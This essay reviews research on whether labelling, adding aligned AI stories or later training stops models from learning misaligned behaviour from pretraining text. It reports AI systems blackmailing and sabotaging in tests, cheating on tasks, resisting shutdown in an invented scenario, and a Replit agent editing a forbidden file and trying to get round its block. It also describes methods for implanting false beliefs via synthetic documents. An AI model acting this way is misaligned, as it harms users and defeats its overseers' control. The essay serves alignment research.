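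Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a version of the effect mathematically. They treat a model as a pool of components, each with its own probability distribution Pᵢ over outputs o and a weight βᵢ. The weights add up to one, and Z scales the result so that the probabilities do too:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

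Suppose training gives more weight to a benevolent component, Luigi, but the model's overall output has to stay close to what it was. Other components must then cancel most of Luigi's added influence. Components that resemble Luigi can lose weight, but if that doesn't cancel enough, an opposing component, Waluigi, has to gain weight.

This proof depends mainly on the requirement that the output stay close to the original. That requirement reasonably describes fine-tuning that penalises large changes to a model, but it describes control tokens poorly, because nothing requires a model given a control token to behave much as it would without one.

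A second theorem in the same paper is more favourable to labelling. For a given small change to the model, bringing out the Waluigi component and then suppressing it reduces bad outputs more than reinforcing Luigi alone. Training on bad text under its own token and then banning the token is a similar strategy, though the theorem is not about tokens. Lee and colleagues present their results as a theoretical baseline and do not claim that such components can be found in any particular model. The earlier finding that models pretrained on more toxic text were, up to a point, easier to detoxify is some experimental evidence for the same idea. Separating the bad category sharply makes it easier for the developer to suppress, even though it may also make it easier for an attacker to call up.

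### Who decides what counts as bad

Some labels require little judgement. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a large open model, describes training examples that begin with a readable string giving their content type, language, domain and source. A developer can fill in much of that from records of where the text came from. It is much harder to decide whether an essay stereotypes AI or whether its author is lying, and a developer who wants to use those labels has to decide before training can start.

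Dearnaley accepts this, writing that alignment becomes "a matter of building good classifiers for unaligned human behavior". The developer also has to list the kinds of bad behaviour in advance and work on each one separately. Something like anger varies in degree, which a yes-or-no tag can't record, so Dearnaley suggests grades of intensity.

In practice, another model will often do the labelling. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open data for AI, describes a system in which a fine-tuned language model reads about 2,000 words of a document and writes its labels. For a sample news story, it used only the body of the article. Such a labeller can recognise tone and genre, but it has no information about a document beyond the text it reads. The invented passage about the shutdown command doesn't show whether it came from a thriller or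 an incident report, so the labeller would have to guess, and the label would present that guess as fact to the model in training.

More careful labelling would also not solve a further problem with reliability labels, because people can only rate claims they can check. A model trained on their ratings might learn that "reliable" means true, or that it means whatever careful people believe. The two meanings fit nearly every labelled example equally well, but they differ on questions nobody can yet answer, where a trustworthy label would be most useful.

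One defence of labelling is that the other remedies need the same judgements. A filter has to decide which documents are bad, and reinforcement learning has to decide which answers are good. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers are limited and that a model can exploit their mistakes, for instance by taking advantage of gaps in the human raters' knowledge. But they point out that a developer has to obtain the labels only once and can reuse them in many training runs. People can also inspect and correct the labels before training begins. And if a labeller wrongly marks a harmless document as bad, the model can still learn from it, which is impossible once a filter has deleted it. How often labellers make such mistakes has to be measured separately.

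### When moving a behaviour is worth it

Critics are right that labels do not erase what a model learns from the text. If a developer needs a model to be unable to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, labels are the wrong tool, because one determined user who gets past them may be enough to cause the harm.

Resisting shutdown is a different sort of problem, because the model doesn't need to be ignorant of how an AI might do it, and alignment researchers may want it to know. The main concern is how often the model resists when nobody has asked it to. In the invented example, a good label reduced misbehaviour under the suggestive prompt from 31 to 6.6 per cent, even though a tenth of the bad text was mislabelled. That would be a large improvement for an operator who controls the label, but a much smaller one against an attacker who can keep searching for a stronger prompt. The improvement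 also depends on the model keeping what it learns under the two labels as separate as the formula assumes.

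## The case for changing the data mix or relying on later training

A developer might not need to label stories of rogue AI. It could instead leave them in the training text and add many documents in which AI behaves well, or rely on post-training, on the assumption that it overrides most of what the model learned earlier. Several groups tested these ideas in 2026, and their results support adding good examples more than relying on post-training alone.

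### Adding accounts of AI behaving well

Tice and colleagues pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each and varied only the text about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed nearly everything about AI, 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, and more documents from the same collection replaced it. The other two learned from ordinary text plus generated documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total and described an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI took the misaligned course in one model's documents and the aligned course in the other's.

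The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from well-known texts on AI safety. The researchers generated documents based on 2,671 of the questions, with nearly 3,000 of each kind per question. They held back the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether any effect would carry over to scenarios without matching documents.

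The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. For the last column, the researchers told the models that they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

| Training text | Questions behind the documents | Textbook questions | Questions behind the documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
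| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect before post-training, and it carried over to the textbook questions. They had a much larger effect than removing the bad text, and the developer didn't have to find that text to use them. However, they lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker than the figures of 45 and 51 per cent might suggest. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50 per cent. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest preference for one position, so part of its 45 per cent may come from choosing answers by position rather than content. Adding misaligned documents also made no difference on the textbook questions.

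The harm was much clearer when the misaligned documents came only late in training. When Tice and colleagues added them only in midtraining, the rate rose to 67 per cent on the main questions and 60 per cent on the textbook questions. When they instead added the documents in a short extra stage after midtraining, the rate on the main questions reached 73.5 per cent. Both models were trained on about a tenth as many misaligned documents as the model that scored 51 per cent.

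Tice and colleagues also tried two other kinds of good example, and both did far worse than the main documents. One was public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The other was a set of stories about a virtuous character named by a new symbol, which did better than ordinary text when the prompt used the symbol. Novels are mostly plot and scenery, and the main documents were also much closer to the test questions.

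Many of the successful documents contain bad conduct, or at least an AI considering it. The AI sees why the misaligned option would be useful, then rejects it. The story explains why a scheme is bad, while a control token only marks it as bad. That might be why these documents work better than deletion. A model that has read almost nothing about AI in dangerous situations has little to draw on when a question describes one.

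### Why bad text might help later correction

All four models then received the same post-training. The model trained with aligned documents kept its lead, at 9 per cent against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The differences also remained after a further 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice training, which a customer might add to improve a model's skills.

The 21 per cent result is odd because the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, and better than the one trained on almost nothing about AI. The same thing happened on the textbook questions, where lower scores are better and it scored 14.5 per cent, against 31.3 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

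Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target later, and they cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. That paper's explanation starts from the way a network stores concepts. A feature such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal state, and because there are more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one, the paper defines its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

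Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Suppose the direction that represents toxicity in a model's internal state has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for a harmless feature. Pushing the state one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from the harmless feature, and the model gets worse at something unrelated. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, a rare feature overlapped less with the others as researchers added more examples of it. More toxic text in pretraining might likewise reduce toxicity's overlap with other features, so that later training could suppress it with less damage.

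The researchers tested this on models with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean web text fixed and added posts from 4chan, which made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the mixture. On one set of prompts, the model without 4chan scored 41 out of 100 for toxicity and the one with 10 per cent scored 50. They then steered both models away from toxicity by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Weak steering lowered the clean model's score to 36 and the 4chan model's to 16. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, the method Tice and colleagues used, brought the scores to 39 and 27. The benefit began to shrink when 4chan text exceeded roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the mixture.

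The experiment also tested labels. Two more models learned from text that labelled every sentence's toxicity, with a number for one model and a plain statement for the other. Both received a non-toxic label in the test. They scored 22 and 19, slightly worse than the steered 4chan model's 16. But steering is an extra intervention. When the 4chan model had only a written request to be respectful, it scored 29, worse than both labelled models. On a second set of prompts, it did better than they did, scoring 25 against their 28 and 30.

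I doubt that this fully explains the 21 per cent. The models that read misaligned documents only in midtraining or afterwards ended post-training at 42 and 43 per cent, well above the 34 per cent for ordinary text, so exposure to bad examples did not by itself make a model easier to correct. The model that had read them from the start also began to improve early in midtraining, before any post-training and while it was still reading misaligned documents at the same rate. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain this. They trained each model only once, so chance could also explain it.

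The experiment has other limits. It tested models on choosing between two written answers, which is far easier than acting well over a long task with software tools. Post-training included no reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people rather than power-seeking by AI. Aligned documents also didn't protect against emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice.

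No model in the main comparison was trained on labelled text, so the experiment shows what misaligned documents can do to a model but not whether a token marking them as bad would have limited the damage.

### Anthropic's stories about good AI

Anthropic has tried a similar remedy on much more capable models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly attribute Claude's blackmail to the gap in its safety training, which they think left Claude treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story. They also considered whether training had rewarded the behaviour by accident, or whether the behaviour had spread from training on other skills.

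Further reinforcement learning on harmlessness reduced misalignment even in a model without special preparation, which would be surprising if harmlessness training had caused the misalignment. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the prompt called the AI something other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character and changed the model's expectations of other AIs less.

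The researchers then tried to change those expectations directly. They generated stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories reduced misbehaviour significantly, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set that combined such stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In another experiment, about 12,000 stories in which characters set healthy boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

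These results show that good stories can help, but they are only indirect evidence that bad ones caused the blackmail. Good stories might improve behaviour whatever the source of the problem. To test the cause, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without the science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

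The stories changed the model's conduct even though they were clearly fictional. This weakens the hope that marking a story as fiction will stop a model from taking it as a guide to behaviour. If recognisable fiction about good AI can improve a model, similar fiction about bad AI can presumably make one worse. To prevent that, a label would have to do more than identify the story as fiction, which the model could already tell from the text.

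It is unclear why fiction helped Claude but did little for Tice and colleagues' models. Anthropic's stories described the character's reasons and feelings as it made decisions. Anthropic's models were more capable, so they may have been better at applying what they learned in one setting to another. Anthropic also got its best result by mixing stories with direct descriptions of how Claude should behave.

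### The view that later training matters more

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* treats pretraining as a minor influence on a model's values. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. Claude also seems to share Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal welfare, although most people who write on the internet care less about these subjects. Even Claude's unwanted habits, such as flattery, usually seem to come from what post-training rewarded.

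The group also cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on fake documents stating that Claude often cheats on its tasks. The model cheated more afterwards, but every type of post-training that addressed its behaviour sharply reduced the cheating. The researchers had also used the documents in a separate stage of fine-tuning, where they probably influenced the model more than they would have among trillions of other tokens.

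The AI Futures Project expects companies to spend a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning on hard mathematics and programming problems, which may teach a model to pursue success and treat rules as obstacles. It cites an AI agent at Replit, a software company, that edited a critical file against instructions and then tried to get round the block the company had set up. If the main danger comes from this kind of training, labelling old science fiction does little to reduce it. The group admits that it knows of no formal argument linking a training stage's share of computing power to its share of influence on a model's values.

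OpenAI tested this more realistically, using a model similar to its o4-mini and 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. One copy of the model was trained on aligned documents, another on misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar problems, without any safety training. They still ranked in the expected order on the original two-choice questions, though the gaps were smaller. The kind of document made little difference on most tests of conversation, where both models trained on the documents behaved as well as the third model or better. The three models' average results were indistinguishable on tests in which they acted as agents.

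*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how little later training it can take to reverse what a model learned earlier. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can either follow a charter that shares out the work fairly or hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter also meant hiring the cheapest crew. When the charter and the price later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13 per cent.

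In conversation, the altered model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence even without conflicting examples. In a smaller model that answered without reasoning first, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous problem.

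Other results show that earlier text can have a lasting effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, and that the two worked well together. However, their reinforcement learning encouraged harmlessness, as the documents did, while OpenAI's was aimed at solving problems. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they ought to behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

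Most of these findings fit together if early text matters mainly where later training leaves a question open. The charter examples with only one sensible answer were consistent with more than one motive, and the model learned its motive from the documents. A few examples that made the motive clear were enough to override the documents. Claude's blackmail seems to have arisen from a similar gap in later training.

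Early text helps fill such gaps, but not reliably. Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The large model followed the other two rules 53 per cent of the time if it had been trained on charter documents beforehand, and 19 per cent of the time if it hadn't.

Better post-training can sometimes greatly reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests, but this only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 per cent. So did a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, even though these were quite unlike the tests.

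The AI Futures Project is probably right that later training has more influence, but a developer can't show a model how to behave in every situation it will meet. Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice and colleagues' experiments, now accepts that shaping pretraining text is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through the post-training that companies use. It is now looking for starting points that survive reinforcement learning.

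### Adding good text and labelling bad text

People who favour labels can reply that a developer can combine them with other remedies. Turner's list of remedies included adding good examples and conditional training, and *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* called for researchers to compare the options at a small scale before an AI company tried them at a large one. The AI Futures Project refers readers to the same list in case its own view is wrong.

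Tice and colleagues suggest that a developer could combine methods by adding accounts of aligned AI, recontextualising some of the natural discussion of misalignment, and deleting only the most harmful material, such as detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning. Recontextualising a text means changing how it is presented while keeping its content. A label is the simplest way to do this, and written commentary is more elaborate. OpenAI also mentions control tokens as one way to put undesirable text in context so that it might do some good.

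Labels would have to add something that good examples do not already provide. Their main advantage over deleting text is that they preserve knowledge, but adding good examples does this too. The model that scored 9 per cent was also trained on all the ordinary web text, including text about rogue AI.

The experiments of Tice and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much labelling could add to a better data mix. When they added aligned documents and removed most other text about AI, the model gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time after post-training, against 9 per cent when they only added the aligned documents. A label that worked exactly as well as deletion would therefore reduce misaligned answers by about 2 percentage points on these questions. The reduction could be larger if the contrast between labelled bad examples and unlabelled good ones taught the model something that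 deletion cannot, or in harder settings where good examples help less.

The late-stage experiment would be a good place to look for such a gain. Misaligned documents raised the rate from 45 to 73.5 per cent with only a billion tokens of extra training, half of them from generated documents. Tice and colleagues have released the models and the texts, so a researcher could repeat that stage with a bad token on every misaligned document and then ask the same questions without the token. A rate near 45 per cent, rather than 73.5, would mean that the label had prevented most of the increase.

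## Whether models apply reliability and fiction labels to what they learn

A bad token could prevent that increase only if a model learned something different from a marked document than from the same document unmarked. Researchers have tested this most directly with factual claims, because they can invent a claim, train a model on it with a label, and then ask about it without the label. Here a model "believes" a claim if it answers and acts as though the claim were true. Models can learn to discount a source that has often been wrong, but they largely ignore a plain written warning that a document is false.

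### Tags with a track record

Berglund and colleagues' experiment with invented news outlets gave an early hint that a model can learn which source to favour. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used tags that had no meaning when training began. They fine-tuned Pythia, an openly available language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about famous people. They gave each person a random alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and wrote definitions linking the aliases to the names. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters, so it might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".

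1. The model first trained on definitions together with questions and answers that used only the aliases. Under one tag, the answers always fitted the person in the definition, so the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Under the other tag they never did. If a definition linked an alias to Socrates, the answers about that alias were false of Socrates.
2. The model then trained on definitions of new aliases, some under each tag, without any questions or answers. The tag was the only clue to whether a definition was worth relying on.
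3. The researchers asked questions about the new aliases, leaving the tags out.

The new definitions were equally accurate under both tags, so a model that ignored the tags would have done equally well on both groups. The actual model did better on the aliases whose definitions were tagged reliable. The difference was small but appeared across 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, which means that it had learned the ones tagged unreliable but used them less, although nothing in the second round of training rewarded it for doing so.

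The effect depended on how often each tag came before a correct definition. When both did so half the time, the model treated them alike, and it treated them more differently as the tags became more informative. When the tags were right 95 per cent of the time, the model already relied more on wrong definitions under the good tag than on correct ones under the bad tag, even though the questions and answers in its training data showed which definitions were correct. If models learn to rely on a label, labelling errors could therefore do more harm.

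Krasheninnikov and colleagues also included a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions under this unfamiliar tag than with those under the reliable one, and they could not explain why. The experiment shows that the model relied less on definitions with the unreliable tag than on those with the reliable tag, but it doesn't show that the reliable tag made the model rely on a definition more than it otherwise would have.

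### What a tag changes during learning

A gradient records how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error on a piece of text, and training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. Write g_d for the gradient on a definition and g_q for the gradient on a question about the same person. To a first approximation, a training step of size η on the definition changes the error on the question by

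−η × (g_d · g_q)

Learning the definition also improves the model's answer to the question if the two gradients point the same way, but not if they are at right angles. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the angle for people whose definitions the model had not yet trained on. They found the gradients better aligned under the reliable tag, so the tag already affected how much training on a definition would improve the answer.

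They also considered whether the model stores the tag along with the fact and uses it when answering a question. To check, they trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state as it processed a question, which tag had come with that alias's definition. The classifier could not predict the tag when it stood at the start of the definition, as in the main experiment. This is awkward for advocates of labelling, who hope that a model will remember both a false claim and that it is false. In this experiment the model seems to have just learned less from the text.

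The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size, which is encouraging for labelling at commercial scale. It shrank when the researchers used larger batches, averaging over more examples in each training step, and nearly disappeared when each batch covered almost the whole dataset. Pretraining normally uses large batches, so the effect may be weaker there. The cause is uncertain, though, because the models trained this way also learned less overall.

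### Useful text, truthful voices and famous mastheads

Labels had a much larger effect in an experiment on memory. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models from scratch on invented biographies and calculated how many bits of biographical information each model stored per parameter. With 100 exposures to each fact and no junk in the training data, the models stored about one bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, their capacity for the useful biographies fell by a factor of 20. Putting one special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

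Allen-Zhu and Li did not tell the models which documents were valuable, and they compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org. But the useful biographies differed from the junk in how often the same people reappeared, and neither kind was truer than the other. The token helped by marking which text was useful to memorise. Like MeCo's random strings, it contained no information about reliability.

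A label can carry information about truth to new subjects only if reliable sources have something in common. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, using a very small model and made-up arithmetic. Every equation began with the name of an agent, in effect a source label. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, the true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, and the false meaning subtraction, so that they give 1. In one version of the data, two agents used nearly all the operators correctly and two used nearly all of them wrongly. In another, each agent was right about a different set of operators. Only the model trained on the first version learned that an agent who was right about some operators was likely to be right about others.

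Real sources fall between these extremes. A medical journal and an encyclopaedia share a sober style and a good deal of accuracy, but a newspaper can be reliable about politics and still get nutrition wrong. Joshi and colleagues found signs that models form a general representation of a truthful speaker. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions, and its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the rate to 10 per cent, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help. Some of the gain may come from a shortcut, since "no" is often the right answer in that test. On a different set of misconceptions, the rate rose only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error.

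Ordinary training also teaches models roughly which publishers people trust. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, gave image-reading models screenshots of the same article under different newspaper mastheads and asked whether the source was credible. One model with 7 billion parameters ranked the *New York Times* highest and the *National Enquirer* lowest of eight outlets. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with professional ratings, though with so few outlets the true figure could be far lower. Larger models tended to match the ratings better. But these tests concern how a model judges a page it is shown, and a model that rates a tabloid as unreliable might still absorb the tabloid's claims in training.

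### Warnings on false documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found something close to that in *Believe It or Not*. They used synthetic document finetuning, which implants a claim by further training a model on generated documents that all assert or imply it. For each of 24 false claims, they generated about 40,000 documents, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on the mixture. The claims ranged from plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour, to absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

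In one case the documents stated that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained model used 450°F when it wrote software for an oven, and the false temperature affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Belief in most claims, though not the absurd ones, persisted after a debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, and after an instruction stating that the model had just learned something false and should answer from common sense.

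Slocum and colleagues then varied how trustworthy the documents looked. Well-known people and institutions vouched for the claim in one version, invented ones did in another, and nobody did in a third. Belief was the same in all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced it somewhat, but also changed much else in the documents.

Explicit warnings did little better. The researchers began every document with a line saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version pointed out exactly which parts were false, and another attributed the document to "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The model easily spotted the warning when asked whether such documents were trustworthy, but this understanding made almost no difference to what it came to believe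 during training.

They also tried placing a meaningless tag before every document, without training the model to predict the tag. This made the model much less likely to mention the false claim in unrelated conversations, but it still treated the claim as true.

An instruction to pretend did prevent belief when the training examples were conversations. Each conversation began with a statement that certain claims were false and that the model must act as if they were true. Once the instruction was removed, the model no longer believed the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role without changing how it ordinarily answers. When the same instruction was added to documents, it stopped belief only in the absurd claims, though it weakened belief in others on one demanding test. The formats may have differed in effect because a conversation gives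 the model a role to play, whereas a news article about cake temperatures does not.

A model that learns to state a falsehood without believing it may become more misaligned on unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of teaching a model the same false outcome of a recent event. They generated one set of answers by instructing a model to assert the outcome, and the other by describing a world in which it had happened. Training on the second set produced deeper belief and, for 11 of 12 facts, less misalignment on unrelated questions. Among models trained on the first set, those that still represented the truth more strongly were more misaligned. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so these models never saw a label explaining why they were saying false things. Including such a label might change the results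 for both behaviour and belief.

The wording of a warning may also matter, but the evidence is weak. In informal experiments posted on a forum, attributing a false document to a known fiction author, or quoting an expert who rejected it, reduced belief more than a flat denial of about the same length. This would make sense if models respond best to the kinds of signal found in ordinary text. But the experimenter tested only one claim, and later conceded that the result came largely from differences in phrasing and from the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim. The experiments therefore don't show that fiction labels work better than falsehood labels.

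In a small test of plain denial, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first round of training and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when they asked for the name behind an alias, but not when they asked about facts such as the country where the person had lived.

### Editing the gradient instead of the text

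*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) tested much stronger warnings on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Emphatic statements before and after each document said that its contents were untrue. Two tests used about 10,000 documents each, one set describing the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and the other describing an invented dentist in Portland. The remaining tests used a handful of short texts on each of 24 invented novelists and each of 50 other invented subjects, with a separate training run for each.

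The scores below are the share of answers that coherently treated the content as false. Penman marked strictly, so a model that made up opening hours for the dentist counted as accepting the premise, even if it never repeated the claim.

| Test | Unmarked documents | Documents marked false | Unmarked documents with Goggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Dentist | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
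| Novelists | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Other invented subjects | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.94 |

Across the four tests, the marked documents average 0.09 and the unmarked ones 0.15. The dentist test accounts for all of the difference, and its unmarked score is very uncertain, so the warnings probably did no harm, but they certainly didn't help much. Slocum and colleagues found that warnings weakened belief in absurd claims, so the Sheeran result is worse than their findings would suggest. Their model was nearly nine times larger, and its prior knowledge may have been harder to override.

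Penman's remedy, called Goggles, leaves the documents unmarked and changes the gradient they produce. It works with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original weights W₀ and trains two small matrices, A and B, alongside them. For an input x, each adapted part of the network then computes

output = W₀x + BAx

Each pair of matrices gets its own small editing network. During training, the editor takes as input the internal activations that the document produces, the gradient from later in the network, and the current contribution of A and B. It uses these to calculate a correction, which it adds to the gradient before A and B change. The editors are not used after training, which leaves an ordinary fine-tuned model.

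To teach the editors which corrections to make, Penman generated about 40,000 documents on some 4,000 false or invented subjects, and recorded how the original model answered questions about them when its instructions described the content as fictional. An inner training loop fine-tuned a copy of the model on the documents through the editors, without those instructions. An outer loop compared the copy's answers with the recorded ones and adjusted the editors to bring them closer. Penman also included unrelated questions to keep the editors from disturbing the rest of the model's knowledge.

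A model trained this way can describe an invented material in detail while calling it fictional, which is what advocates of labelling want. Its scores on two general tests stayed within the margin of error of the original model's. A second set of editors taught the model that the documents came from a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and scored between 0.90 and 0.99. That model mentioned Redwood mainly when a question raised whether the content was real.

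Training one set of editors took about 190 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and a developer needs a new set for every kind of label and every model. Penman tested the method only with LoRA on a model with 8 billion parameters. The method fails if the later fine-tuning uses a lower learning rate than the editors were trained with. The margins of error come from reshuffling the documents, so they don't show how much the results would vary with newly trained editors. On the two longer tests, a simpler method did at least as well. It trains the model on the documents and, at the same time, on the answers the model would give if it knew the documents were false, but it needs new questions and answers for every subject.

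### Beliefs tied to a tag

Goggles suggests that a model can learn about a claim without adopting it if it is taught how across thousands of subjects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, taught a model with a label in the text, but their label was meant to make it believe a claim rather than doubt it. Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false during a test, and Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe whatever they put inside a "facts" tag in its prompt. Each training document followed a tag stating the false claim that the document treated as true.

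Training on more distinct claims made Qwen3-8B much more likely to believe claims that had not appeared in training. On simple questions about those unseen claims, its rate of belief rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and to 0.86 after 10,000. Adding more documents about each claim stopped helping after about 100 documents. The model had learned a general rule about the tag, which more documents on one subject could not have taught it.

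For labelling, the model's beliefs without the tag matter more. After training on the tagged documents alone, the rate of belief without the tag was at least 0.56. Sutradhar and Roger fixed this by adding ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant claim, all answered as the original model would. With these examples and a low learning rate, belief without the tag stayed at its level from before training. When they doubled the learning rate, it rose again.

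They also checked whether reading so many confident falsehoods had damaged the model's sense of what exists. For an entity e, they asked whether it was real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

The measure of separation is the average of p(e) over 24 real entities minus its average over 24 fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1. One set of fictional entities was famous, such as Hogwarts and Gotham, and the other was newly invented, such as the Ondari River.

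| Model | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, invented entities | Average p(e) for invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Trained on one false claim, no tag | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Trained on many false claims, with tags | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

Training on a single false claim without a tag made the model much more likely to accept other nonexistent things as real. Tagged training had a much smaller effect, but the tagged model also trained on the ordinary requests, so the tag may not explain the whole difference. All the models remained confident about real entities.

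This result is limited evidence about warnings for two reasons. First, the tag contained the claim itself, which is far more informative than a mark reading "false". Second, a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, went along with the tagged claims about as often but usually cited the tag as its source. It presented the claims as its own knowledge at most a fifth of the time, so it seems to have treated the tag more as an instruction.

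### Why the results conflict

Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to explain the failures. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, as did Sutradhar and Roger, and in both cases the labels had an effect. In both experiments, the label made a difference across many separate claims in the training data. Slocum and colleagues' warnings appeared tens of thousands of times, but always on the same claim, and nothing else in the data showed that the warnings were accurate.

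The way training works makes this explanation plausible. Suppose every document that gives 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes carries a warning. A model can predict those documents equally well by learning that 450°F is the right temperature or by learning that documents with warnings tend to give 450°F. Only text without a warning can separate the two, because training penalises a model that predicts 450°F where that text gives 350°F. A random sample of web pages will contain very little about cake temperatures, so it provides little of this evidence. The questions and answers in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first round of training supplied evidence of this kind, as did the ordinary requests that Sutradhar and Roger added.

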